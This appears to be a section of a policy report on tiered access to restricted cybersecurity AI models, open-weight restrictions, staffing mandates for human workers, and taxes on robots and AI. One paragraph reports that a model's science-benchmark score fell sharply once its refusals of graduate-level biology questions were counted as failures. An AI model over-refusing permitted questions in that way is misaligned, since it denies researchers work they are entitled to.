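OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI relied on automated tests and expert assessments, and at first allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced security work.

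OpenAI now offers two levels of special access, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue makes several models less likely to refuse security work, but only Red does this for Astra, and individuals can't apply for Red. In OpenAI's August test, its general model completed 1.5 percent of advanced security requests with ordinary access and 2 percent with Blue. A specialized model available through Red completed 95 percent.

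### Who gets full capability

Paying is not enough to get access to a restricted model. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Anthropic at first limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organizations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newer restricted model starts at $8 per million input tokens, less than the $10 Anthropic charged for the public Fable 5.1.

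Large firms still have an advantage. OpenAI generally forbids Daybreak members from using their access in services for customers, but it has a separate program for partners. Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco among the companies that will use these models to protect their customers. An independent security consultant can apply for Blue and test a client's systems with the client's permission, but a partner with Red can offer tests that she can't. She might have to join such a firm to keep doing advanced work, which would weaken her bargaining position even if she were just as skilled as before.

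The developers have taken some steps to help smaller defenders. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reports that in April OpenAI expanded an earlier version of its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company also invites nonprofits, critical infrastructure operators and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidized access. Anthropic uses Mythos in a product that scans programs for flaws and suggests repairs. All its enterprise customers can use the product without direct access to the model.

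Most workers lose little from these restrictions. An accountant, for example, can prepare tax returns with Fable as well as a large firm can. Biologists lose more, because Anthropic sends questions about life-sciences research to its Opus models, as its *Made with Fable 5.1* explains. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the earlier Fable 5 fell from 93 to 56 percent on graduate-level science questions when testers counted its refusals as failures. That drop overstates the practical loss, since another model often answers, and Anthropic has since made its biology safeguards much less likely to block elementary and medical questions.

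Access has widened quickly in some cases. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic first limited a Mythos model to a handful of organizations, then released a public version with safeguards less than three months later. But temporary restrictions can create a permanent advantage. If a developer releases a better model every four months and fully opens each one after eight, firms with early access always stay two models ahead.

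Developers also have a financial interest in deciding whom to trust. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considers defensive cybersecurity sales a critical source of revenue.

Tiered access also leaves customers dependent on the developer's government. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that in June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Screening users was so complicated that Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. OpenAI then agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6 during its preview. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* attributes the June order to concern about foreign users, not to a specific flaw. The government later lifted the restrictions, but it had taken central control without the catastrophe that Drago and Laine expected to come first. A Lawfare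 analysis warns that when the standards are unknown, approval may depend at least as much on good relations with officials as on safety.

### Whether to restrict open weights

Anthropic's two-level release illustrates the strongest argument for restricting open weights. Fable and Mythos have identical weights, and the programs that block hacking requests run outside the model. If Anthropic published the weights, anyone with enough hardware could run something close to Mythos without those programs, and nobody could recall the weights. If one person in ten million wants to cause mass harm, a group of 100,000 vetted users probably contains none of them, but 200 million users would include about 20. The accountant might lose some clients by waiting six months for a better model, but a pandemic could kill millions. Anderljung and Hazell conclude in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restrictions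 on some capabilities will probably become more necessary as AI improves.

But a national ban stops only people who obey it. It can't erase copies that people already have or prevent developers in other countries from publishing more, so attackers could keep using models that hospitals and small firms had given up. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Enforcement was possible only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, and AI has no comparable bottleneck. A ban would also leave people renting AI from companies that can withdraw it, as Anthropic withdrew Fable.

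Opponents also cite encryption, which the United States classified as a munition in the early 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a student, sued for the right to publish his program, and a federal judge ruled that code is speech. In 1996, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a list with far fewer restrictions. The precedent is limited because courts have protected code as speech only in narrow circumstances and encryption is mainly defensive.

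Briefly delaying the publication of models with particular dangerous abilities would address much of the case against a ban, because it would give defenders time without trying to stop the spread forever. Ordinary work seldom needs those abilities. Kimi K3 lags in hacking, which suggests that, for now, people can have economically useful AI without the most dangerous skills. But Kimi's developer may close that gap, and a delay works only if no other developer publishes an equally dangerous model first.

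By late 2026, governments had moved toward selective restrictions. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the New York Times, reports that the White House preferred banning specific Chinese models to banning all of them. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, which face competition from cheaper Chinese models, were privately lobbying for restrictions, although OpenAI had signed a public letter against regulating open weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put the developers of Chinese models on its trade blacklist and was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. In December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance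 was defending open weights, partly on the grounds that they lower costs.

China could restrict open models more, because its developers make many of the best ones. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft rules from October that could require a license to export advanced models. The criteria include training with 10^26 arithmetic operations, having at least two trillion parameters, or ranking among the world's top ten. The government invited comments until November 15. Some online services would be exempt, so foreigners might still be able to rent models they could no longer download.

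Small models would probably stay below the limits on size and computation, so the rules would mainly affect the largest and best open models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 40 billion parameters, about the most that fits on a gaming graphics card, would therefore reach 10^26 operations only after training on some 400 trillion tokens, far more than developers normally use.

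## What happened where laws and contracts required human workers

The most direct way for governments to keep people in production is to forbid companies to operate without them. Workers are then legally required, whether or not they are economically needed. For example, if an accountant must sign every tax return, the law still requires the accountant after AI stops making errors.

### Train crews since 1907

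A 1907 Arkansas law required six people on most long freight trains: an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen. The fireman tended the furnace on steam locomotives. When diesel engines arrived, the railroads said he had nothing useful left to do on freight trains and accused the unions of featherbedding, or preserving unnecessary jobs. The unions and the state replied that he still watched the track and passed signals, and that he could take over if the engineer collapsed. In 1958, Arkansas voters decisively rejected a proposal to repeal the law.

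The railroads had more success in Congress. In 1963, facing a national strike, Congress forced both sides into arbitration, which Time called the first it had ever imposed in peacetime. The arbitrators ruled that the railroads could eliminate 90 percent of firemen's jobs, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963). There were about 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains. SMART-TD's *Lac-Megantic adds voices on crew size issue* recounts that the railroads had to phase the jobs out, and that the process protected the people who then held them.

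State laws slowed the change further, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Engineers v. Chicago, R.I. & Pac. R. Co* (1966) that the arbitration didn't override them. Several states loosened or repealed their laws. California adopted a *Railroad Anti-Featherbedding Law* in 1964, New York repealed two of its three crew laws in 1966, and Washington's voters repealed their state's six-person rule by ballot initiative the same year. Arkansas kept its laws, and in 1968 the Supreme Court upheld them, leaving the decision to the legislature. Accidents had increased between 1964 and 1966, while crews were shrinking, but the trial court had found the statistics unsatisfactory either way.

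The average train crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Some railroads have since moved to one-person crews. In 2013, a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the explosions killed 47 people. American regulators proposed a two-person minimum in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019, saying their data didn't show that one-person crews were less safe. They issued a two-person rule in 2024, after more than 98.5 percent of some 13,500 public comments supported it. Railroads sued, and the court upheld the rule 2–1 in August 2026. The engineers' union, BLET, credited the Trump administration with defending a rule that the Biden administration had written.

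National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that one-person crews have operated safely and that no substantial data support the requirement. The court said that major accidents are rare, so regulators who wanted statistical certainty would have to wait for trains to crash. Safety is therefore a durable reason for a staffing rule when accidents are rare but catastrophic, because a few years without one don't disprove the danger.

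The rule also allows exceptions. A large railroad may run a train with one person if it convinces regulators that this is at least as safe as using two. Many smaller railroads need only give notice and take certain precautions, unless they want to start carrying hazardous materials with one-person crews. In April 2026, First Coast Railroad was seeking permission to use one-person crews, according to PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026). Regulators justified requiring a second crew member partly by listing eight safety functions that conductors perform and automatic train control doesn't. If better technology performs them, regulators will find it harder to refuse the railroads' applications.

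### Gas station attendants

New Jersey banned self-service gasoline in 1949, and Oregon followed in 1951. Nearly half the states had such laws in the late 1960s, according to The Conversation's *Why Jersey girls and guys still don't pump their own gas*. Most dropped them as pumps became safer and drivers could pay by card. Oregon's stated reasons for its ban were fire safety and attendants' jobs, according to Land Line's *Oregon authorizes self-serve gas throughout state*.

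An attendant adds more to the cost of a gallon at a gas station that sells less. If an attendant costs $18 an hour, she adds 9 cents a gallon at a station that sells 200 gallons an hour, but 90 cents at a rural station that sells 20. Rural stations also had trouble finding people to work at all hours, and Oregon's legislators exempted them from the attendant requirement first.

Oregon repealed its ban on self-serve gas statewide in 2023, during a labor shortage. Newser's *NJ's Ban on Self-Serve Gas Now the Last of Its Kind*, citing Quartz, reports that half of the state's pumps had closed because stations couldn't staff them. By then, drivers in 48 other states had been pumping their own gas for decades, which had tested the argument that self-service was a fire risk. Fortune (2023) reports that one Oregon senator told colleagues he had "yet to light myself on fire". The House passed the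 bill 47 to 10, and the Senate passed it 16 to 9.

Oregon still requires stations that offer self-service to provide attendants for at least half their pumps, according to the Missoula Current. Stations must also charge the same price at both kinds of pump, according to CSP Daily News' *Oregon Allows Self-Service Fueling Statewide*, so drivers who fill their own tanks help pay for the attendants.

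New Jersey still banned self-service gasoline in May 2026, when Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) appeared. Station owners had originally sought the ban to stop a competitor from undercutting them with self-service. By 2022, owners wanted self-service to ease their labor shortage and lower prices, but many drivers and politicians opposed the change, according to Michigan Public (2022). The ban has outlasted the owners' support because voters came to like it. New Jersey's gasoline is also cheaper than that of neighboring states, which helps the ban survive, but this doesn't show that attendants cost nothing, since taxes and other costs differ too.

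### Dockworkers and screenwriters

Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts won job protections through a three-day strike in October 2024. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, then negotiated a contract that runs until September 30, 2030. It covers 24,000 people at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. The top hourly wage rises from $39 to $63.

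The contract, published as USMX's *Master Contract*, forbids fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also forbids remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Operators may control new cranes in the storage yard remotely, but the terminal must have at least one operator per crane whenever it is serving ships and trucks at the same time. An employer that breaks the technology rules owes a workers' fund $10,000 a day, and the union may stop work if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation.

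Yet the union has less power to block partial automation than before. The previous contract allowed no semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and protections (Fortune, 2024). Under the new one, if they still disagree after 120 days of local talks and a month in a joint committee, an arbitrator decides. An employer can get a binding decision in about seven months, plus the time the hearing takes. According to Fortune (2025), the deal gives ports more leeway to modernize.

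Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that a semi-automated crane needs less labor than an ordinary one, even with the extra job the union won for each crane, and that the Port of Virginia plans to add 36 such cranes to its existing 116. The contract therefore guarantees that people remain in the work but allows the labor per container to fall.

Dockworkers also receive money from the technology that replaced them. Shipping containers eliminated much of the work of handling loose cargo, and since 1960 the industry has paid a royalty on containers that union members don't pack or unpack. Royalties of $1 a ton now supplement wages and help fund health care. The royalty compensates dockworkers without requiring unnecessary work, but future payments depend on the union's ability to renew the contract.

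Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. Their agreement that year barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or requiring writers to use AI, and it set minimum numbers of writers for many television series. The WGA, the writers' union, reports that the 2026 agreement keeps all the AI protections and runs until May 1, 2030. Studios must now notify the union if they license scripts to train commercial AI systems. From January 2027, more programs will be required to have two writers besides the head writer during production.

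These terms apply to each production but don't guarantee a number of productions. WGA (2026) said it had negotiated during an "industry contraction" that had reduced the number of jobs, though it didn't blame AI. Most of the writers' minimum rates will rise by about 11 percent over four years, while the top dock wage will rise by 62 percent over six. This comparison exaggerates the difference in bargaining strength between writers and dockworkers, because the writers chose to put much of their bargaining effort into a health fund. But a port strike delays other businesses' goods within days, while a studio can keep releasing finished programs for months during a writers' strike.

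### Competitors outside the rule

Location protected jobs at ports and gas stations. A port in New Jersey can't move to Rotterdam, and a driver who is low on fuel needs a nearby pump. Port employers complain that automated foreign ports are more efficient, but most cargo bound for the East Coast still has to land in North America. Writers have weaker protection because viewers can switch from a union-written series to a video made with AI by a company outside the union agreement.

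Freight can also switch from trains to trucks. In the crew-size case, the railroads cited a warning in a study that automation might give trucking companies a labor-cost advantage. Truck drivers have had trouble winning a similar staffing rule. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. Texas allows trucks to run without a driver, and the company Aurora began commercial trips there in 2025. If only one state required drivers, trucking companies would have a reason to put their warehouses in neighboring states.

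Illinois's 2025 Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids companies to offer therapy delivered by AI. Its stated purpose is to keep patients safe. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. People in Illinois can still discuss a divorce with a general-purpose chatbot, and if enough of them prefer that to paying a therapist, therapists will lose clients without anyone breaking the law.

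### Approval without review

A rule that requires a person's approval may preserve very little work. Suppose the law makes an accountant approve every tax return an AI prepares. She can approve 48 in an eight-hour day if she spends ten minutes on each, but 2,880 if she spends ten seconds, so her employer would need one accountant instead of 60. The dock contract avoids this problem by specifying how many people must operate the cranes, and the writers' agreement does so by specifying how many writers a program must employ.

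The health insurer Cigna showed how human approval can become a formality. ProPublica reported in 2023 that a Cigna computer system flagged claims for denial and company doctors signed off on them in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to examine a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures.

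Even with more time, reviewers may still defer to the algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded from the research that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that having people oversee a faulty system can make it look legitimate. He proposed that before using an algorithm, agencies show that it is appropriate and that people can oversee it effectively. By that standard, many rules requiring human approval would fail as safety measures even if they saved jobs.

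California's September 2026 law against firing decisions made by AI alone raises the same problem. Such a law can give a worker a manager to argue with, which helps if the manager has the time and authority to overrule the software. But it protects the manager's role in the decision more than the worker's job, because the manager can still decide, after a careful review, to replace the worker with AI.

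### Whether a required job gives leverage

The main objection to all these rules is that whoever gives workers leverage can take it away, just as a society that reserves the job of judge for people can stop doing so. When legally required workers refuse to work, employers can push to change the rule instead of meeting the workers' demands.

Oregon's repeal supports this objection. Stations couldn't legally operate their pumps without attendants, and attendants were scarce, which should have put them in a strong position. The legislature responded to the shortage by repealing the requirement. Similarly, the threat of a national strike led Congress to set up the arbitration that eliminated most railroad firemen's jobs.

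A legally required worker can demand no more than it would cost the employer to change the rule. Suppose a railroad would lose $2 million if it couldn't staff a train's second position. If it couldn't avoid the rule, it would pay the crew up to $2 million to keep the train running, but if it could get an exemption for $150,000, it would pay them at most $150,000.

But changing a rule can be hard. Oregon's ban lasted 72 years, and New Jersey's has lasted 77. Arkansas's crew law was more than 60 years old when the Supreme Court upheld it, long after diesel engines had removed the fireman's original task. Organized workers helped defend the railroad laws, and many voters in Arkansas and New Jersey supported their states' rules. Such workers have real leverage, but it depends on voters and officials who could withdraw their support.

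Dockworkers had a different kind of leverage because ports needed them to unload ships. A three-day strike was enough to bring employers to a deal, and the dockworkers won rules that will protect them until 2030 even if cranes improve faster than expected. This suggests that workers should seek such rules while employers still need them, as advocates of using AI's remaining limitations to buy time would expect. The dockworkers will have to bargain again in 2030, when ports may need them less.

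Defenders of staffing rules reply that the time is valuable because it preserves workers' skills and organization. The dock contract supports the claim about skills, since it requires an operator to control the vertical and horizontal movement of new yard cranes. People who do this every day could keep a port running if the automation failed. A gas station attendant's job preserves no comparable skill, because most drivers can learn to pump gas in a few minutes. The railroads support the claim about organization, since a rail union joined the federal government in court to defend the two-person crew more than 60 years after the firemen's defeat.

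Unions can also pursue interests that differ from their members'. Railway Age's *Rail labor may rue its crew-size strategy*, a column critical of the unions, says officers of the conductors' union worried that agreements allowing one-person crews would cost it dues as members retired. The column also reports that the engineers' union had an agreement on part of one railroad that would let engineers work alone for higher pay if the conductors lost their fight against one-person crews. The remaining engineers would earn more, but fewer workers would be able to stop the trains by striking.

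Gradual phase-outs also shrink the protected group. They spare current workers a sudden loss, and employers accept them because the cost eventually disappears. If 5 percent of the protected workers leave each year and nobody replaces them, only 36 percent remain after 20 years. Those who remain may be well paid and secure, but they have fewer colleagues to strike with and fewer votes to defend the rule.

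## What natural experiments show about taxes and subsidies

A government can make human workers cheaper to employ relative to machines instead of requiring firms by law to employ them. American tax law does the opposite by taxing labor more heavily than equipment and software. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated an effective tax of 25.5 to 33.5 percent on labor. They estimated that the effective tax on the return from equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

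About half of this decline came from more generous depreciation allowances, which set how quickly a company may deduct a machine's cost from its taxable income. The 2017 law let companies deduct the whole cost of most equipment at once through 2022. The deduction then shrank each year until a July 2025 law restored it permanently, so the 5 percent estimate is again a reasonable guide. Companies that borrow can pay even less, because they also deduct the interest. Under the 2020 paper's formula and its figures for 2018, full deduction makes the tax on a debt-financed machine slightly negative, in effect a small subsidy.

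### One purchase at two tax rates

Suppose a company can either employ a worker or buy a $500,000 machine that does the same work. The worker takes home $70,000 a year after a 30 percent tax on labor, so she costs the company $100,000. The machine loses 15 percent of its value each year, or $75,000, and investors want a 4 percent return after tax, or $20,000. Without taxes, the machine would cost $95,000 a year and the worker $70,000.

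With a 5 percent tax on the investors' return, the machine costs $96,053 and the company buys it, even though it uses more resources than the worker does. The machine would still be cheaper per unit of work if it got 3 percent less done. If the return were taxed at 30 percent, as labor is, the machine would cost $103,571 and the company would keep the worker.

Taxing capital more heavily would have less effect on AI, because computer hardware wears out or becomes obsolete quickly and the tax falls only on the return left after that loss. A $100,000 server that loses 40 percent of its value a year costs about $44,000 a year. Raising the tax on its return from 5 to 30 percent would add only about $1,500 to that. Cutting the tax on labor would do more. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that the best rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital. With labor taxed at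 18 percent, the worker in the example would cost about $85,000 instead of $100,000.

They estimate that moving from the tax rates of the 2010s to the best ones would raise employment by 4 percent, though the gain in welfare would equal only 0.38 percent of consumption. If the government couldn't change those rates, they would add an automation tax of about 10 percent, which they estimate would raise employment by 1.1 percent. A machine would then be worth buying only if it cut the cost of a task by more than the tax. The tax would stop the company in the example from buying its machine, which saves 4 percent, but not from buying an AI agent that did the work for half the price. This fits their reasoning that barely profitable automation displaces workers while adding little to output, but it means the tax would protect fewer jobs as AI got cheaper.

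Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that this reasoning leaves out what displaced workers go on to produce. For example, cashiers can do other work once a store installs self-checkout machines. Some evidence cited in the 2020 paper suggests that cheaper equipment can create jobs. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared American counties whose industries gained a lot from faster tax deductions for equipment with counties that gained less. Employment rose 2 percent more and investment 3.3 percent more in the counties that gained most, while wages didn't change. This is compatible with the theory, which distinguishes better machines for already automated tasks from machines that take over new tasks. A tax deduction for equipment covers both, so its overall effect on jobs can be positive.

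### Farm workers and car engines

At the end of 1964, the United States closed the bracero program, which brought in seasonal farm workers from Mexico, partly to raise American farm workers' pay. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none. The closure removed almost half a million workers, but the researchers found no sign that farm wages or the employment of American workers rose more in the states that lost the most braceros. Farmers in those states bought machines, such as tomato harvesters, and grew less of the crops that no machine could pick.

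The tomato harvester already existed, so this is evidence about adoption rather than invention. Shmuel San's *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (2023) found that inventors responded too, with more patents for the crops that had lost the most workers. The episode suggests that employers turn to machines when labor becomes scarce or expensive, and that scarcity gives workers little bargaining power where a machine is almost ready. But it involved a sudden loss of workers rather than a tax, so it can't show how farmers would respond to a small change in price.

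Car engines provide better evidence that prices can redirect invention. Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, followed car patents across 80 countries. Because carmakers sell in different markets, they face different average fuel prices, including taxes. Those with 10 percent higher prices filed roughly 10 percent more patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and fewer for combustion engines. Companies with a long record in combustion engines tended to keep improving them. If AI companies behave similarly, incentives to build tools for workers will be more effective before the companies have invested heavily in replacing workers.

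But a government that taxes fuel doesn't have to decide which engines are clean, because a driver with a cleaner engine buys less fuel and so pays less tax. A government that wants to discourage replacing workers has no similar input to tax, since AI that helps an accountant may use just as much electricity and computing power as AI that replaces her.

### South Korea's smaller robot credit

South Korea has come closest to testing a robot tax. Until 2017, small companies could subtract 7 percent of the cost of automation equipment from their tax bills, medium-sized companies 5 percent and large ones 3 percent. In 2018, the government cut the credit to 3 percent for medium-sized companies and 1 percent for large ones, so a medium-sized company buying a $100,000 robot paid $2,000 more in tax. Researchers could treat the change as a natural experiment because the new government made it to make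 taxes fairer and help small companies compete, not in response to how companies used robots.

Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, found that automation fell sharply after a tax change in Korea. In the newer version of the study, a chapter of *Essays on the real effects of Taxation* (2026), Korean industries installed about 30 percent fewer robots after the change than the same industries in Japan. Installations in the two countries had followed similar trends before the change.

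A 30 percent fall is large for a price increase of about 2 percent. Earlier research cited in the chapter found that ending a different tax break reduced investment by 17 to 20 percent. On the chapter's assumptions, that tax break was worth nearly as much per machine. The Korean government also raised taxes on top incomes and cut research credits for large companies at about the same time, which may have added to the fall. The estimate also depends on the statistical method, and another method gave a result that could be due to chance. The company accounts cover only Korean entities, so a group that moved its investment to a factory abroad would look the same as one that invested less.

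The effect on jobs is much less clear. The 2025 version reported that affected companies employed more people. The 2026 version finds this only among companies that weren't short of money, and the average effect across all companies can't be distinguished from zero. Companies with enough money moved resources from robots to workers and other investment, and their sales and profits improved, which suggests the credit had been paying for robots that weren't worth buying. Companies short of money just invested less. In a separate study that the chapter cites, Kang and colleagues found that employment rose about 3.8 percent in one group of medium-sized companies while earnings per worker fell.

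The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes robot taxes, cites the Korean study to argue that such taxes reduce automation without reliably adding jobs (*Industries Impacted by Quasi-Robot Tax South Korea Reduced Industrial Robot Installations*, 2026). That is a fair reading of the study's average results, but ending a wasteful subsidy can be worthwhile even if it creates no jobs.

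Japan tried the opposite policy, a tax credit for productive equipment. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that eligible companies adopted more robots. The study's Japanese summary, *ロボット特売中* (2024), adds that companies didn't cut staff right after adopting robots, and their staff and sales grew one to three years later. Total employment may not have risen, because companies often buy robots when they already expect to grow, and they may take customers from rivals that then cut jobs. The Japanese and Korean results both suggest that taxes and subsidies change the number of robots more predictably than the number of jobs. But both concern industrial robots, which take over physical tasks, so they are only a rough guide to AI.

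### What optimal-tax models recommend

The case for taxing robots, like Korinek and Stiglitz's case for steering, depends on redistribution being costly. Governments can't observe what people could earn, so they tax what people do earn, and high income taxes discourage work. A tax on robots raises the pay of workers who compete with them, so less redistribution through the income tax is needed.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) model workers in routine jobs who chose their occupation before robots became cheap. They find that a government should tax robots while those workers are still in the labor force and can no longer change occupation. Once those workers retire, the best tax is zero, because younger people can choose other occupations and a robot tax would encourage them to enter routine work.

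*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2023) derives the best tax on robots from their measured effects on wages at different income levels, and puts it at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. The paper also shows that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality is rising, because the rate depends on how much having one fewer robot would narrow pay gaps, not on how wide they already are.

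*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that, in its model, a tax on AI becomes worthwhile only when workers in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. An example would be an accountant whose pay has fallen so far that she is thinking of becoming a plumber.

Taxes of this size would seldom determine whether an employer replaces a worker with AI. If an AI agent costs $50,000 a year and an accountant costs $100,000, a 3.7 percent surcharge raises the agent's price to only $51,850. Preserving workers' leverage, which these models omit, would require much higher tax rates, and those would reduce output more.

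### Nine ways to favor workers

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu and colleagues consider nine policy directions that might correct the bias they see toward automation. The evidence for these directions varies.

| How it works | Policy directions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Government buys or funds tools | Health care and education; AI expertise in government; research grants; competitions for funding | Public money has spread technology quickly, but not necessarily to workers' benefit |
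| Prices | More equal taxes on labor and capital | Companies respond, with uncertain effects on jobs |
| Bargaining power | More competition among AI companies; a voice for workers; ownership of expertise | Mostly theory, though some unions have won terms on technology |
| Access to work | Looser licensing | Licensing raises prices, with mixed effects on quality |

Public buying has the best record of changing what a whole sector uses. A 2009 law paid American hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalized those that didn't. In less than a decade, the share of hospitals with such records rose from about 10 percent to nearly 100 percent. Another federal program subsidizes Internet connections for schools, and by 2021, 95 percent of public school classrooms had Wi-Fi. Neither program tried to make staff more valuable, so their success in spreading technology is not evidence that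 a government can choose technology that helps workers. Many doctors complain that electronic records gave them more paperwork.

A public insurer might do better by basing its payments on who provides the care. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that Medicare and Medicaid could set their payments to support care by nurse practitioners who use AI. A clinic would then have a reason to employ the nurse whichever software it chose. This works much like a staffing rule and could be abused in the same way, with nurses merely approving what the software proposed.

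Governments need their own AI experts to write such terms. Acemoglu and colleagues propose directing some federal research grants toward AI that improves people's decisions, though experiments suggest such AI is hard to design. The government spent almost $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024, but companies now hire most new AI researchers. Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest prizes for competing teams, to avoid funding one favored supplier. They admit that this means letting many publicly funded companies fail, as China does, and that American politics might not allow it.

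The measures on bargaining power would help workers influence AI themselves. Stricter scrutiny of mergers could help start-ups whose tools compete with large companies' automation software. Worker organizations could press for limits on surveillance and untested AI. New property rights could stop an employer from freely training AI on its accountants' work and then dismissing them. But a right that accountants could sign away when hired would protect them very little, so it would probably need the backing of a union or a legal minimum.

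Looser licensing fits awkwardly with the other directions. It would let nurse practitioners do more of doctors' work and paralegals more of lawyers' work, which could raise the pay of the larger group and lower prices for patients and clients. But it would also make doctors' and lawyers' expertise less scarce, and by Acemoglu and colleagues' definition, a technology with that effect is not clearly pro-worker.

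### Proposed and approved taxes on AI

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes several ways American politicians had proposed by July 2026 to make AI companies pay. In September 2025, Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund for workers and infrastructure, financed by technology companies. Senator Bernie Sanders later introduced a bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centers' energy use. Tax measures have an advantage over other AI laws because Congress can pass major ones by a simple majority, without the larger Senate majority needed to end a filibuster.

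Virginia's lawmakers went further and approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity data centers use. The tax may help cover the costs that data centers impose on their neighbors. It is a weak way to favor workers because it makes all computing more expensive, including the computing behind tools that assist people.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, which would add a percentage to what an AI company bills for the tokens its model processes. Cloud computing companies would check the token counts, since AI companies could misreport them. The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

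Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid making production less efficient. This is standard advice for raising revenue, but it means the tax would not discourage firms from replacing workers with AI. An accounting firm that replaced its staff with AI agents would pay nothing, because the agents are a business expense, while someone who asked a chatbot for help with her own tax return would pay. Extending the tax to businesses would cover the accounting firm, but it would also cover accountants who work with AI. A firm could also avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own machines, a problem that Irwin and colleagues list as unsolved.

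### Whether officials can tell the tools apart

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) that governments lack the knowledge to pick technologies that help workers. Its best example is the cash machine, which seemed certain to replace bank tellers. The machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. An official who had taxed cash machines to protect tellers might have prevented those jobs. The number of tellers later fell when customers moved to online banking, so whether a technology helps or replaces workers can also change over time.

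Acemoglu and colleagues concede that it is difficult to target work that complements people "in the abstract", so they start with health care and education. Knowing a sector well reduces this difficulty but doesn't remove it. Software that drafts lesson plans can give a teacher more time for each pupil, or it can let a school assign her twice as many pupils. The school chooses between these uses after the government has paid.

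A government could instead tax the effects of automation, for instance by charging companies that lay off workers after automating their jobs. But companies can respond by hiring fewer people, which is how employers already seem to be adjusting to AI. A new company that never employed accountants would pay nothing, even if it took all its clients from a firm that employs them. Irwin and colleagues also rate layoff taxes as hard to audit.

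Companies can also relabel what they buy. The usual industrial definition of a robot is a reprogrammable machine that moves along at least three axes, so a tax based on it would not cover two-axis machines or software. If a government taxed "automation software", vendors would have a strong incentive to call the same product an assistant and add a token step for a person, such as pressing a button.

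Some taxes are easier to avoid by relocating than others. ITIF warns in *Hyundai Motor's Humanoid Robot Debate and Korea's Real AI Challenge* (2026) that countries that adopt robots slowly may lose factories to faster adopters. Factories are expensive to move, but AI companies can move profits on paper. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that a government can fully tax robots where they operate, but that profits from owning an AI model can leave the country regardless of where the servers are. A tax on sales to local customers is harder to avoid by moving profits.

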